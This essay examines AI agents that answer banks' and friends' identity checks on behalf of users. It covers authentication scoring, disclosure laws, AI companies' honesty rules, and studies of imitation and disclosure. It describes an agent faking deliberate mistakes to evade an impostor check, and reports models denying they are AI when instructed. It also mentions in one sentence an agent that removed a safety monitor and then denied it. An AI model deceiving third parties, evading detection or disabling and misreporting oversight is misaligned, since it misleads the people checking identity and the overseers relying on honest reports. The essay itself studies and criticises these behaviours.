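These results are fairly good evidence that autobiographical questions work against people who have to guess, but little evidence about how well they work against someone who can read the records. Addas and colleagues calculate that GeoSQ has about 2⁹⁴ possible combinations of answers, far too many to try, but a program with the user's location history only needs to look up ten entries. The researchers encouraged participants to use the internet, and some looked up their answers in their Google timeline, a log of where their phone had been, or checked their trips in a transit app.

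What an agent can look up depends on its access. An agent that can read only its user's mail and messages could probably name the hotel in case A, but not the app the user had open at 2:53 on Thursday.

### A score that allows for forgetting

Since users get so many answers wrong, Das and colleagues proposed scoring the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. People tend to repeat their mistakes. Someone who remembers calls well and apps badly this week will probably do the same next week, and an impostor would have to match that pattern as well as find the answers. The formula is:

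score = [*k* × P(answers | user) ÷ (P(answers | user) + P(answers | impostor))] × *S*

- **P(answers | user)** is the chance that the user would produce this exact sequence of right and wrong answers. It comes from multiplying together the user's past success or failure rates on each kind of question.
- **P(answers | impostor)** is the chance that a particular kind of impostor would produce the same sequence. The designer has to decide which kind to expect.
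- ***k*** is the prior, the chance before any questions that the person answering is the user. Das and colleagues treat it as a constant close to 1, because phones are usually in their owners' hands.
- ***S*** is the share of questions on which the result matches expectation. The system expects a right answer wherever the user's past success rate is at least 50%, and a wrong one elsewhere.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, would give this instead:

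P(user | answers) = *k* × P(answers | user) ÷ [*k* × P(answers | user) + (1 − *k*) × P(answers | impostor)]

The formula of Das and colleagues differs from this in two ways. It leaves the priors out of the denominator, so with *k* set to 1 the part in brackets is what Bayes' theorem would give if half of all attempts came from impostors. It also multiplies the result by *S*, which is not part of the theorem. Das and colleagues added *S* because an impostor who behaved nothing like the user could otherwise score well by behaving differently from the impostor the designer expected. The result is therefore a score rather than a probability.

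### One session of five questions

Suppose a user normally answers each of three questions about calls correctly 80% of the time, and each of two questions about apps correctly 30% of the time. The system then predicts that the user will get the three call questions right, then the two app questions wrong.

Suppose also that the designer expects an impostor who is always correct, and that all five answers come back right. The score works out as follows, with *k* taken as 1:

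1. The chance of this from the user is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.046.
2. The chance of it from the always-correct impostor is 1.
3. The part in brackets is 0.046 ÷ 1.046, or about 0.044.
4. Three of the five results match expectation, so *S* is 0.6.
5. The score is 0.044 × 0.6, or about 0.03.

If the designer instead expects the impostor to guess at random from ten options, the chance that the impostor gets all five answers right is 1 in 100,000. The part in brackets is then almost exactly 1, and the same five answers score 0.6.

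| Answers given | Score if the designer expects an always-correct impostor | Score if the designer expects a random guesser |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| All right except one app question | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calls right, apps wrong (the user's usual pattern) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five wrong | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The table also shows how crude the always-correct model is. One mistake rules out an impostor who never makes any, so the score jumps from 0.03 to 0.80. A caller who knows nothing scores 0.40, far above one who knows everything. Das and colleagues, who use a scale of 0 to 100, suggest that a score of perhaps 40 could be enough to read non-sensitive information. In their own data, random guessers averaged about 15 or lower after five questions.

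The formula in step 3 also leaves out the priors. If 99 in 100 attempts came from the user, Bayes' theorem would give an 82% chance that the user had given the five right answers, rather than 4.4%. A perfect session is suspicious under either calculation, but with these priors it probably still came from the user.

### What happened with simulated impostors

Das and colleagues ran the formula on the sessions from their field study, with five kinds of simulated impostor:

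- a random guesser;
- a friend or relative who knows the plausible answers, such as the few people the user ever texts;
- an always-correct impostor, such as malware that copies everything the phone records;
- a more technical friend or stalker who also knows how often people in general get each kind of question right;
- an impostor who has all the right answers and deliberately gets some wrong, to match the average person's mistakes.

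After five questions, real users scored just over 70 when the designer expected any of the first three impostors. The always-correct impostor often scored higher than the user unless the designer had expected it, in which case it scored nearly 0.

This makes sense if the user usually gets most of the questions right. The system then predicts a right answer to nearly every question, so an impostor who makes no mistakes matches that prediction better than the user, who makes some.

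The impostor who made deliberate mistakes was the hardest to catch and at times scored the same as the user. Expecting this impostor worked, but it also lowered the real user's score to about 45 after five questions. Albayram and Khan likewise argue that someone who knew every answer would still have to imitate the user's errors and timing, but they didn't test anyone like this.

### An agent that remembers everything

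An agent with access to the logs can answer all, or almost all, of these questions correctly. In case A, suppose the bank asks about five recent card payments and the agent finds all five receipts. Its perfect recall could reveal that the caller isn't the customer, but only if the bank expects some callers to have perfect recall. A bank that only counts correct answers would become more confident that it was speaking to the customer.

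Expecting such callers seems to harm users little, since they still scored just over 70 in the simulations. But Das and colleagues learned each participant's mistakes from about 90 answers, and few banks question a customer that many times. A bank could use average error rates instead. If customers relying on memory answer 64% of questions correctly, an always-correct agent is about nine times as likely as they are to get all five right.

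Even so, most callers with five right answers would be human. If agents made up 4% of all callers, which is the middle of the range Male gives for Reality Defender's customers, they would make up only about 28% of that group. With ten questions, agents would be about 78% of the callers who got every answer right, but at 22 seconds an answer the check would take nearly four minutes. It would also flag customers who look up their own receipts, as it would have flagged the GeoSQ participants who had their timelines.

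Real agents also make mistakes, such as opening the wrong hotel receipt. The bank could allow for this by assuming that an agent is right 95% of the time instead of always. In the worked session, five right answers would still give a score of 0.03, but missing one app question would give 0.58 instead of 0.80.

A bank can't use the score to tell the customer's own agent from a thief's agent that reads the same receipts. If it treats a low score as a sign of theft, it will turn away customers who sent an agent in good faith. It would do better to treat a low score as a reason to ask whether the caller is an AI.

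### Pretending to forget

An agent could avoid detection by copying the impostor who makes deliberate mistakes. It would find all five payments, name three correctly, and either name the wrong shop for the other two or say that it couldn't remember them. It might also wait twenty seconds before answering.

Faking a lapse of memory would add a deception to silent answering. The agent would be saying something it has evidence is false, only to defeat a check designed to catch callers like it. Giving the right hotel at least tells the bank something true about the payment, whatever the bank then believes about the caller. A user's permission to dispute a charge doesn't obviously cover faking mistakes. Doing so could also hurt the user, because a bank that counts right answers may lock the account after too many wrong ones.

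An agent that has said it is an AI has no reason to pretend, since the bank already expects it to look things up.

### Questions that a language model writes and marks

Language models have made it easier to produce personal questions in bulk. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, propose a system that gives a model a document about the user, such as personal information or recent account activity. The model writes questions with reference answers, and the user replies in ordinary language. The model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer, and a separate program measures how similar the two texts are. A customer would no longer fail for answering "the Admiralty stop" when the stored answer is "Admiralty".

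Chan and Chan report that the system accepts 99.5% of valid but differently worded answers and only 0.1% of wrong ones. They tested it on 1,000 prepared questions with model answers, including fixed questions about first pets and recent ones about train stations and cinemas. For each question, they made reworded versions of the right answer and some wrong answers, and had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, mark them. The test didn't involve users recalling their own answers or impostors trying to get in, so the figures don't show how often either group would pass.

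The experiments also didn't include an answerer who held the same documents as the system. Such an answerer would presumably do very well, because an agent that finds the right fact and puts it in its own words gives the kind of answer the system accepted 99.5% of the time. The 0.1% figure applies to wrong answers, which an agent with the documents would seldom give.

Two of the system's protections work only against people who lack the documents. Chan and Chan found that models draw too many questions from the beginning and end of a document, which could help an attacker who has pieced together part of it. They therefore split each document into sections and draw the same number of questions from each. This does not stop an agent that has read the whole document.

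The other protection is to ask more questions when the marking is lenient. Suppose a customer gets 64% of questions right, as in the study by Das and colleagues, and needs seven out of ten to pass. That customer would pass about half the time, while an agent whose answers the system accepted 99.5% of the time would almost never fail. Asking more questions makes guessing harder, but it also gives a forgetful customer more chances to fail.

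Accepting inexact answers still helps customers who remember a fact but not its exact wording. However, the bank has the same difficulty telling whether the customer or a machine remembered the answer.

### A test with a willing stand-in

The closest thing to a test of letting someone else answer a user's security questions comes from online exams. *E-cheating Prevention Measures* (2021) describes an experiment in which Ullah and colleagues asked 31 online students questions based on their profiles during a course. Students who had someone else sit the exam mostly shared the answers with that person by mobile phone, and their response times differed significantly from those of honest students. An agent that already has the user's records wouldn't need to get the answers from the user, so its response times would reveal it differently, if at all.

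A proper experiment would have volunteers connect an agent to their mail, messages, calendar and location history for a month. Researchers would then put the same recent-life questions to several answerers:

- the volunteer, from memory;
- the volunteer, free to look things up;
- the volunteer's agent, with permission to use the records and to ask the volunteer for help;
- the same agent software with the same records but no contact with the volunteer, in the role of a thief;
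- a close friend or partner, without the records.

The researchers would record how many answers were right, which were wrong, and how long each took. If agents fail on different questions from people, a bank might recognise them without relying on perfect recall as the sign. Comparing the permitted agent with the thief's would show whether anything except contact with the user distinguishes them. Some questions should come from records that only the bank holds, because an agent working from the user's incomplete copy may do much worse on those.

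## Whether an answer given in the user's name deceives the asker

Suppose the bank employee in case A asks which city the customer's March hotel was in, and the agent says "Lisbon" in a human-sounding voice. The receipt shows Lisbon, so the answer is true. But the employee asked to find out whether the customer was on the line, and now wrongly believes the customer is.

### How a true answer can mislead

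On the usual philosophical definition, people lie when they say something they believe to be false and intend the listener to believe it. A speaker can also mislead someone by saying something true and intending the listener to draw a false conclusion from it.

Philosophers often illustrate this with a legend about Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop fleeing his persecutors by boat. They caught up with him, failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was near. He truthfully told them that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on, assuming that a man who spoke of Athanasius this way must be somebody else.

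The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners reach such conclusions. They assume that the speaker is cooperating and use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. A bank employee who asks an identity question and hears only "Lisbon" takes the caller to be the customer, because a cooperative caller who wasn't the customer would have said so.

Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implication without self-contradiction. "Lisbon, but I'm not the customer" is an odd thing to tell a bank, but both halves can be true. So an agent that answers "Lisbon" implies that it is the customer without saying so.

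A small change of wording can turn a true answer into a lie. An agent can truthfully say "The hotel was in Lisbon", but not "I stayed in Lisbon", or "yes" when asked "Am I speaking to Dana Reed?" An employee will probably ask that question first, and to avoid lying later, the agent must discuss the disputed charge without ever calling the card "mine". An agent that doesn't disclose that it is an agent is therefore likely to lie at some point in the call, even if every security answer it gives is true.

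Some moral philosophers think misleading is less bad than lying, because listeners are partly responsible for the conclusions they draw. Others, including Jennifer Saul, think the difference seldom matters morally. The first argument is weak in an identity check anyway, because the bank requires its employee to treat a correct answer as a sign that the customer is speaking.

Both definitions are also hard to apply because they depend on intention, and people disagree about whether an AI agent has intentions. An agent told to get a refund may name the city simply because someone asked, without aiming to affect what the employee believes. But users and developers certainly have intentions. A user who gives the agent a clone of their own voice and tells it to call as them plainly wants the bank to think the user is calling. Even if nobody intended the mistake, the employee is about to act on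 a false belief that the agent could correct in one sentence.

### When the answer might imply nothing about the speaker

Defenders of silent answering can argue that answering a security question is like using a door key, which works for whoever holds it and involves no claim to own the house. On this view, the bank has chosen to test whether the caller has a piece of information, and the agent has it. If the bank draws any further conclusion about who is calling, it does so at its own risk.

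Some checks only test whether a person has the right information. An airline website that asks for a booking reference will usually show the booking to anyone who enters it, and the airline knows that a spouse or assistant may be typing. A security question on a bank call seems different, because an employee who hears the answer "Lisbon" and replies "Thank you, Ms Reed" has taken that answer as evidence about who is speaking.

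Grice's point about cancelling an implication suggests a practical test. Suppose the agent had said, "Lisbon, and I'm an AI calling for the customer." If the employee would have carried on, leaving out the disclosure did no harm. If the employee would have stopped or asked for the customer, they were relying on the false implication that the caller was the customer. Fidelis Care's staff, for example, would have had to stop if the call concerned protected health information.

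In the debt call to the unnamed US bank, the agent's answers probably misled the staff if Porter's account is right. If Rizzo's is right, the staff already had doubts, so the answers misled them much less, if at all.

Defenders of silent answering can also argue that banks now know agents may be calling. People who receive a letter signed by a chief executive don't assume that the executive typed it, and bank employees may likewise stop assuming that a caller is the customer in person. Customers' expectations about who they are dealing with are already changing. In a survey of 503 UK adults for *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, 62.6% had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

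But those were customers wondering about companies. Employees have less reason to wonder whether a caller is an agent while agents make only a small share of calls. Even if employees know that agents sometimes call, that doesn't mean the bank accepts it. Banks know that fraudsters phone their call centres, and the fraudsters still deceive them. The answer "Lisbon" would stop implying that the customer is speaking if the bank told its customers and employees that customers' agents could answer security questions.

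The disagreement is therefore about what the asker reasonably takes the answer to mean. If a bank has publicly agreed to accept answers from agents, it can't claim to have been deceived because one employee assumed the customer was speaking. But an agent can't justify its answer by claiming that the question tests only whether the speaker knows a fact, unless something the bank has said or done supports that claim. At most banks today, the reasonable assumption is still that the customer is speaking, so an agent that answers in case A without disclosing that it is an agent usually deceives the employee.

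Case B is clearer. The friend asks about last year's birthday present to find out whether the user is the one replying, and an agent that answers "a scarf" is in effect saying yes. The friend doesn't mean to accept a correct answer from anyone who has the chat history, and probably has no idea that an agent might be replying.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The constitution's standard of honesty rules out both lying and deliberately creating a false impression with a technically true statement, and it applies to anyone Claude interacts with. The constitution also lists habits of a good professional, including not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for.

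Together these passages rule out silent answering in case A, because the bank employee is a third party and "Lisbon" is a technically true statement that leaves a false impression. Claude could still make the call without revealing the user's private information, since declining to reveal something isn't deception.

The constitution's rule on admitting to being an AI is narrower than its general rule against deception. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes it as "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The constitution uses "user" for someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which the bank employee isn't. Read literally, this rule wouldn't protect an employee who asked "Are you a robot?", although the general rule would. The same passage also forbids Claude to deceive "the human" into thinking they are talking with a person.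 "The human" could include the employee, but someone drafting a rule for agents that make phone calls would presumably have said so.

In case B, the answer depends partly on whose statement the message is. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so Claude can write a persuasive essay or play a character without lying. If Claude drafts a reply about the birthday present and the user reads it and sends it, the user is the one answering the friend. If Claude runs the conversation alone, "a scarf" clearly seems to be Claude's own answer, and the friend would be wrong about who answered. The constitution has no specific rule for identity checks or for messages that Claude sends under a user's name.

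### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks of GPT

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

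In case A, faithfulness is a reason to get the user's money back. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", which is hard to reconcile with letting a bank think it is talking to the customer. Care includes attending to the people affected and following professional norms. A human assistant who phones a bank is normally expected to say whom they are calling for, so care is also a reason to disclose.

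It is less clear what happens if the user tells the agent to pose as them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the current Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protecting. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rule against lying was a default, mainly about not misleading the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

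If honesty towards a bank employee is also a default, the user might be able to switch it off. Other parts of the Spec could still stop the agent. Mowshowitz notes that the new version puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. But whether the agent may answer would then depend on whether posing as the customer is illegal, not on whether it deceives the bank. Anthropic's standard is firmer here because it covers third parties directly.

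The revised Spec also has a section on using context such as past conversations and memories. According to Newsroom America, these should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In case A, that is a good reason to search old messages for the charge the user is unhappy about, but not obviously a reason to use their contents to pass a test meant for the user.

The section also warns against giving away private information, but this hardly helps in case B, because the friend already knows what the present was. The agent harms the friend by misleading them about who is writing. Neither this warning nor the five values give a specific rule for a friend's identity check, though honesty and care both count against answering as the user.

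According to Constantin, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Laws on disclosing that a speaker is an AI

Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves mostly protect consumers from companies' bots. In case A, the consumer's bot misleads the company, so most of these laws don't apply. All the laws in the table had taken effect by December 2026, going by the dates set when they were passed.

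| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | In effect since | Does it cover a user's agent phoning a bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot online to mislead people for a sale or a vote | People in California | July 2019 | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people | The people dealing with the system | August 2026 | Possibly, through the agent's developer |
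| Utah's AI disclosure law | Businesses in consumer transactions, if clearly asked; licensed professionals in high-risk cases without being asked | Their customers or clients | May 2024, amended in 2025 | No |
| Maine's chatbot law | Businesses whose chatbot a reasonable consumer could take for a human | Consumers | September 2025 | No |
| New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws | Companies that run AI companions | Users of the companions | November 2025 and January 2026 | No |

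California's BOT Act comes closest to explicitly prohibiting silent answering, since it covers people who use a bot intending to mislead someone about its artificial identity. But it applies only to bots on public websites and apps, and only when the deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Case A is a phone call about a refund, and Case B may take place in an app, but nobody is selling anything there. The law could plausibly apply to an agent that posed as a human on an online marketplace to get a better price for its user's car.

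Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is broader. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must design systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The requirement doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article isn't limited to consumers, so it seems to cover a bank employee.

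A company that sells an agent for making phone calls in the EU would therefore struggle to explain why the agent hides what it is. The case is less clear for a general assistant that the user has connected to a phone service, because its developer can say they didn't intend it to talk to banks. The same uncertainty affects case B. An assistant that drafts messages for its user deals only with the user, but one that chats with the user's friends unattended deals with them directly.

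Article 50 wouldn't make the user responsible. The Act puts some duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems, but its definition excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a customer disputing a hotel charge. The article also requires less than the bank needs, because an agent could say that it was an AI without proving that it had permission.

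The laws also give little guidance on how a system should identify itself during a live conversation, as Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design*. These gaps do not make silent answering lawful, since laws on fraud and account access may apply whether or not the caller is an AI.

### Whether models admit to being AI when asked

Gausen and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI Security Institute, propose that an AI model should disclose that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. To find out whether models already do, they put twenty versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six text models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. They ran each version ten times under each of 35 sets of background instructions, for a total of 7,000 tests per model. They also tested GPT-4o and another of the six, Hume's EVI, by voice.

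The instructions fell into four groups. Some told the model to be a helpful assistant, and others gave it a human character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. A third group told it to stay in that character whatever happened, and the last told it never to say it was an AI. Only a clear admission counted as disclosure. One model that failed to disclose said it was "just a regular guy".

For *RealityTest*, researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and had them write or speak what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether the other party was human. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer-service agent or an AI companion.

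The rates varied widely between models. Among the text models, Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted being an AI 92% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.1, 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13% for GPT-4o. The lowest rate for any text model was 8%. Speech models ranged from 10% to 57%.

The researchers then tried different instructions on the three best text models and the three best speech models. The results are broadly similar to those of the earlier study:

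| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, text models | *RealityTest*, best text and speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No character or role | Nearly 100% for most | 75–91% |
| A character or role to play | Under 50% for most | 52–78% |
| Never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for all | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time when given no role, but less than 5% of the time after a single sentence told it not to admit this. Contradicting such an instruction helps only a little. When Gausen and colleagues began the prompt with "Always disclose you are AI when asked" but later included an instruction to hide it, disclosure was still below 25%.

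Two smaller experiments had similar results. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 after instructing them to keep up a human persona. Each model was asked five questions like "Are you a bot?", twenty times each, and none admitted it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models about their expertise. They mentioned being an AI more than 99% of the time when they had no professional role, but only 36.2% of the time when playing professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser. These questions didn't directly ask whether the speaker was an AI, so the lower figure shows models leaving the fact out, which is less serious than denying it.

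None of these experiments had an agent phone a company for its user, but the instructions are close to what a user might write. "You are Dana Reed, calling about your card" gives the agent a human character, and that alone sharply reduced how often most of the text models Gausen and colleagues tested disclosed that they were AIs. A suspicious bank employee who asked "Are you an AI?" therefore couldn't rely on a "no". The companies' newer models may disclose it more often, but their published rules alone aren't good evidence that they do. Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 both hid that they were AIs when told to, which Anthropic's constitution now forbids.

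In *RealityTest*, the phrasing of the question explained 26% of the variation among text models, while the choice of model explained 18%. An employee who gets an evasive reply would therefore do well to reword the question.

Only 31% of the responses people gave for *RealityTest* asked directly whether a human was writing, and these direct questions were rarest in conversations that looked like scams or other deception. Another 18% were personal questions such as "Are you married?", like the friend's in case B. An agent that can read the user's messages may be able to answer personal questions convincingly, so they are a poor way to find out whether a human is writing.

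The proposal from Gausen and colleagues also leaves a gap that matters for case A. They count "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which the model must answer truthfully. They count questions about a persona or relationship, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", as questions about a role, and a model playing that role may say yes. "Are you Dana Reed?" looks like a question about a persona, so a model could meet their standard while saying yes to the bank, naming Lisbon, and admitting to being an AI only if the employee asked.

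They limit the duty to direct questions so that people who enjoy role-play aren't repeatedly told that their companion is an AI. That limit makes sense for someone who chose the role-play and can end it by asking. But the bank employee never agreed to role-play, so the agent should say it is an AI without being asked.

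## When the person asking is a friend, relative or colleague

In case B, the friend who asks "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" wants to know whether they are talking to the person they care about. A delegated credential doesn't help much, because the friend isn't asking whether the agent has permission. The odd tone that prompted the question is presumably the agent's, so the friend's suspicion is correct. An agent that answers "a scarf" would persuade the friend to drop it.

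Even if the friend mainly fears a scammer, a right answer from the user's own agent doesn't rule one out, because the agent would give the same answer for a thief who had taken over the user's phone. The friend also can't tell from the answer whether the user is well, or has even seen the conversation.

### Why friends and families have started to check

People used to recognise each other by voice and writing style, and software can now imitate both. According to Age UK's *AI scams*, fraudsters can copy a voice from as little as three seconds of audio and use the copy to pose as a relative who urgently needs money. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING* cites a 2024 survey for Starling Bank in which 28% of UK adults thought a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. That figure is a rough guide at best, because people can't always tell a cloned voice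 from a real one.

A question about a shared memory reportedly stopped one such attempt at the carmaker Ferrari in July 2024. Lepido (2024) reports in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that an executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but from an unfamiliar number. A caller with Vigna's southern Italian accent then asked for help with a currency transaction. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the call abruptly ended. Lepido relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment, but Bloomberg saw the messages.

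The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a December 2024 public notice, tells people to create a secret word or phrase with their family in advance. A later FBI notice about fake kidnappings repeats this advice and adds that people should always try to reach their relative before considering a ransom. The Surrey commissioner suggests either a code word or a question about the exact details of a shared memory. Starling Bank's *Protecting you from fraud and scams* suggests texting back a question such as "When did we see each other last?"

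### When an agent can read the messages

The impostor at Ferrari had a copy of Vigna's voice but evidently didn't know about the book. A user's own agent might know such a detail, because it may have years of the user's conversations. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes a plugin that OpenAI released in August 2026. It lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. The user has to install it and grant access, but the other people in the conversations get no notice. OpenAI says ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for it. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, the user can approve each reply or have ChatGPT send replies automatically.

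An agent like this could probably answer Starling's question from the texts in which two friends arranged to meet. With access to the right app, it could also name the book if Vigna had recommended it in writing. If he had mentioned it over lunch and nobody had written it down, the agent would find nothing. A friend who wants to reach the user is therefore better off asking about something that happened face to face, though even that fails if someone later mentioned it in a group chat.

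A code word is safer as long as it stays out of messages. Age UK tells families never to share theirs by text or online, and Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends agreeing on it in person and memorising it. This advice is meant to protect the word from fraudsters, but following it also keeps the word from agents.

People will find this hard to keep up. They forget words they rarely use, just as they forget security answers, so eventually someone will text "What was our word again?" and a relative will reply with it. The word is then in everyone's chat history, where any of their agents could find it. Using the word in a text conversation has the same effect, so a family that has texted its word should choose a new one in person.

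An agent that gives out a family's code word can do more damage than one that gives a bank the name of a pet. For example, a daughter who is travelling might not phone for two days. Her mother texts to ask for the code word, and the daughter's agent, which replies automatically, finds and sends it. The mother stops worrying and looking for her, although nobody has heard from the daughter.

The agent should instead alert the daughter and tell the mother that an AI is handling the messages. If the daughter doesn't respond, the agent should tell the mother that too. The daughter could decide before the trip whether the agent may also tell her mother when she last used her phone.

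The other standard advice is to ring the person on a number you already have. This works well if the person picks up, but some agents also take calls, and if one answered in a clone of the user's voice, the mother would be no better off.

### How well AI passes for a particular person

Friends wouldn't need code words if they could reliably recognise each other's writing. Researchers have tested whether they can by showing people AI imitations of someone they know.

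In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) propose the Personal Imitation Game, a version of Alan Turing's test for three players who know each other. An interrogator chats by text with the other two, who appear under false names. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other is an impersonator pretending to be the target. After up to ten minutes, the interrogator says which is which. When ten groups of three friends played without any AI, interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than chance.

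Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate the lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of conversations, as well as a personality test, a description of the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, software retrieved 50 relevant extracts from the old messages, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the text. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part without knowing an AI was involved.

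In the first test, the AI competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. In the second, the AI competed against the real author, and interrogators chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, since coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 34% of the time for the first test and 26% for the second. The author was also answering two chats at once in the second test, which may have made the real replies less typical. When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI.

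The game's rules barred questions about shared memories because some personal questions would have made it too easy. Players instead had to discuss a set emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. Wellyanto and colleagues give the example "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which is also what the friend asks in case B. The game therefore shows only how well an AI passes when nobody asks such a question.

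A question about a shared memory would be too easy between human players because only the real target is likely to know the answer. An AI with the target's messages may know too, but this system used them poorly. One interrogator recognised the author from a mention of New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI had the same exchange but didn't use it. An agent that searched the friend's own thread for "birthday" would probably do much better, since the researchers had replaced the names in the archive with codes.

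*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design. Its 114 participants had three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or an AI posing as that person. The most convincing AI was a small Llama model trained on the person's messages and given a searchable memory. Participants took it for the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 71% for the real people. The best model without this training reached 25%. Friends and siblings who seldom texted the person also did poorly at telling the AI from the person.

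Unlike asking "Are you AI?", asking about current events or the person's location consistently exposed the models, because they couldn't look anything up. Such questions are much less reliable now, since an agent on the user's phone can search the news and may have the phone's location.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used AI to generate replies to 60 questions from ten years of one volunteer's messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five strangers given a short profile of the volunteer, ranked these replies alongside the volunteer's own. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's reply first, while the strangers preferred some of the AI's replies to the real ones.

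Knowing someone makes it easier to spot an imitation of them, but these studies give little reason to rely on that. They are small, and all the successful imitations came from models released in 2024, so current models may well do better. A friend who can't be sure from the style will naturally ask about a shared memory, which is where an agent with access to their messages has its greatest advantage.

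### Routine replies and direct checks

Most messages between friends aren't identity checks. If a friend asks "Does Thursday still work?" and the agent checks the calendar and replies "Yes, seven o'clock", the friend may assume that the user typed the reply, but would probably make the same plans if they knew the agent had.

The birthday question is different, and it also affects the earlier messages, because the friend now wants to know who confirmed Thursday. If the agent ignores the question and keeps chatting about restaurants, the friend will reasonably conclude that the user is still present. So the agent should stop sending routine replies too, until the user has answered or the agent has said that it is an AI.

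Having the user approve the reply works better with a friend than with a bank, because a user who reads the question before pressing send really is there. It still fails if the friend is hurt and wants to know whether the user remembers the gift, because the agent supplied the memory.

Users can avoid much of this by giving the agent its own name. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, describe Liv, an agent that Borges built and added to group chats with friends. Liv has its own phone number and picture, so nobody needs to ask about a birthday to tell it from its owner. This openness didn't make relations simple, however, and one friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby.

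Borges and Gill also argue that agreeing to have an agent in a chat doesn't mean agreeing to let it process and store everything people write there. Friends who accept Liv in a chat may not realise that it could use their old messages to answer questions about them.

### How people react when they learn that AI wrote a message

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. In one version, Alex was a close friend sending thanks. The others were a job application, an application to be a nanny and feedback from a colleague. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness, after learning different things about who had written the email. Zhu and Molnar put the ratings on a common scale on which 0 is the average:

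| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it all | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or an AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote it all | −0.94 |

One participant who learned that an AI had written the email called Alex lazy and said they would be "very upset and hurt". But participants who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as if Alex had written the whole email, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

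The third row shows how suspicious people are when someone raises the possibility that AI was used for a message. If their impression is an average of the other two cases, weighted by how likely they think each is, they put the chance that AI was used at (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or about one in five. Participants also thought their friends and relatives were less likely than the general public to use AI for messages.

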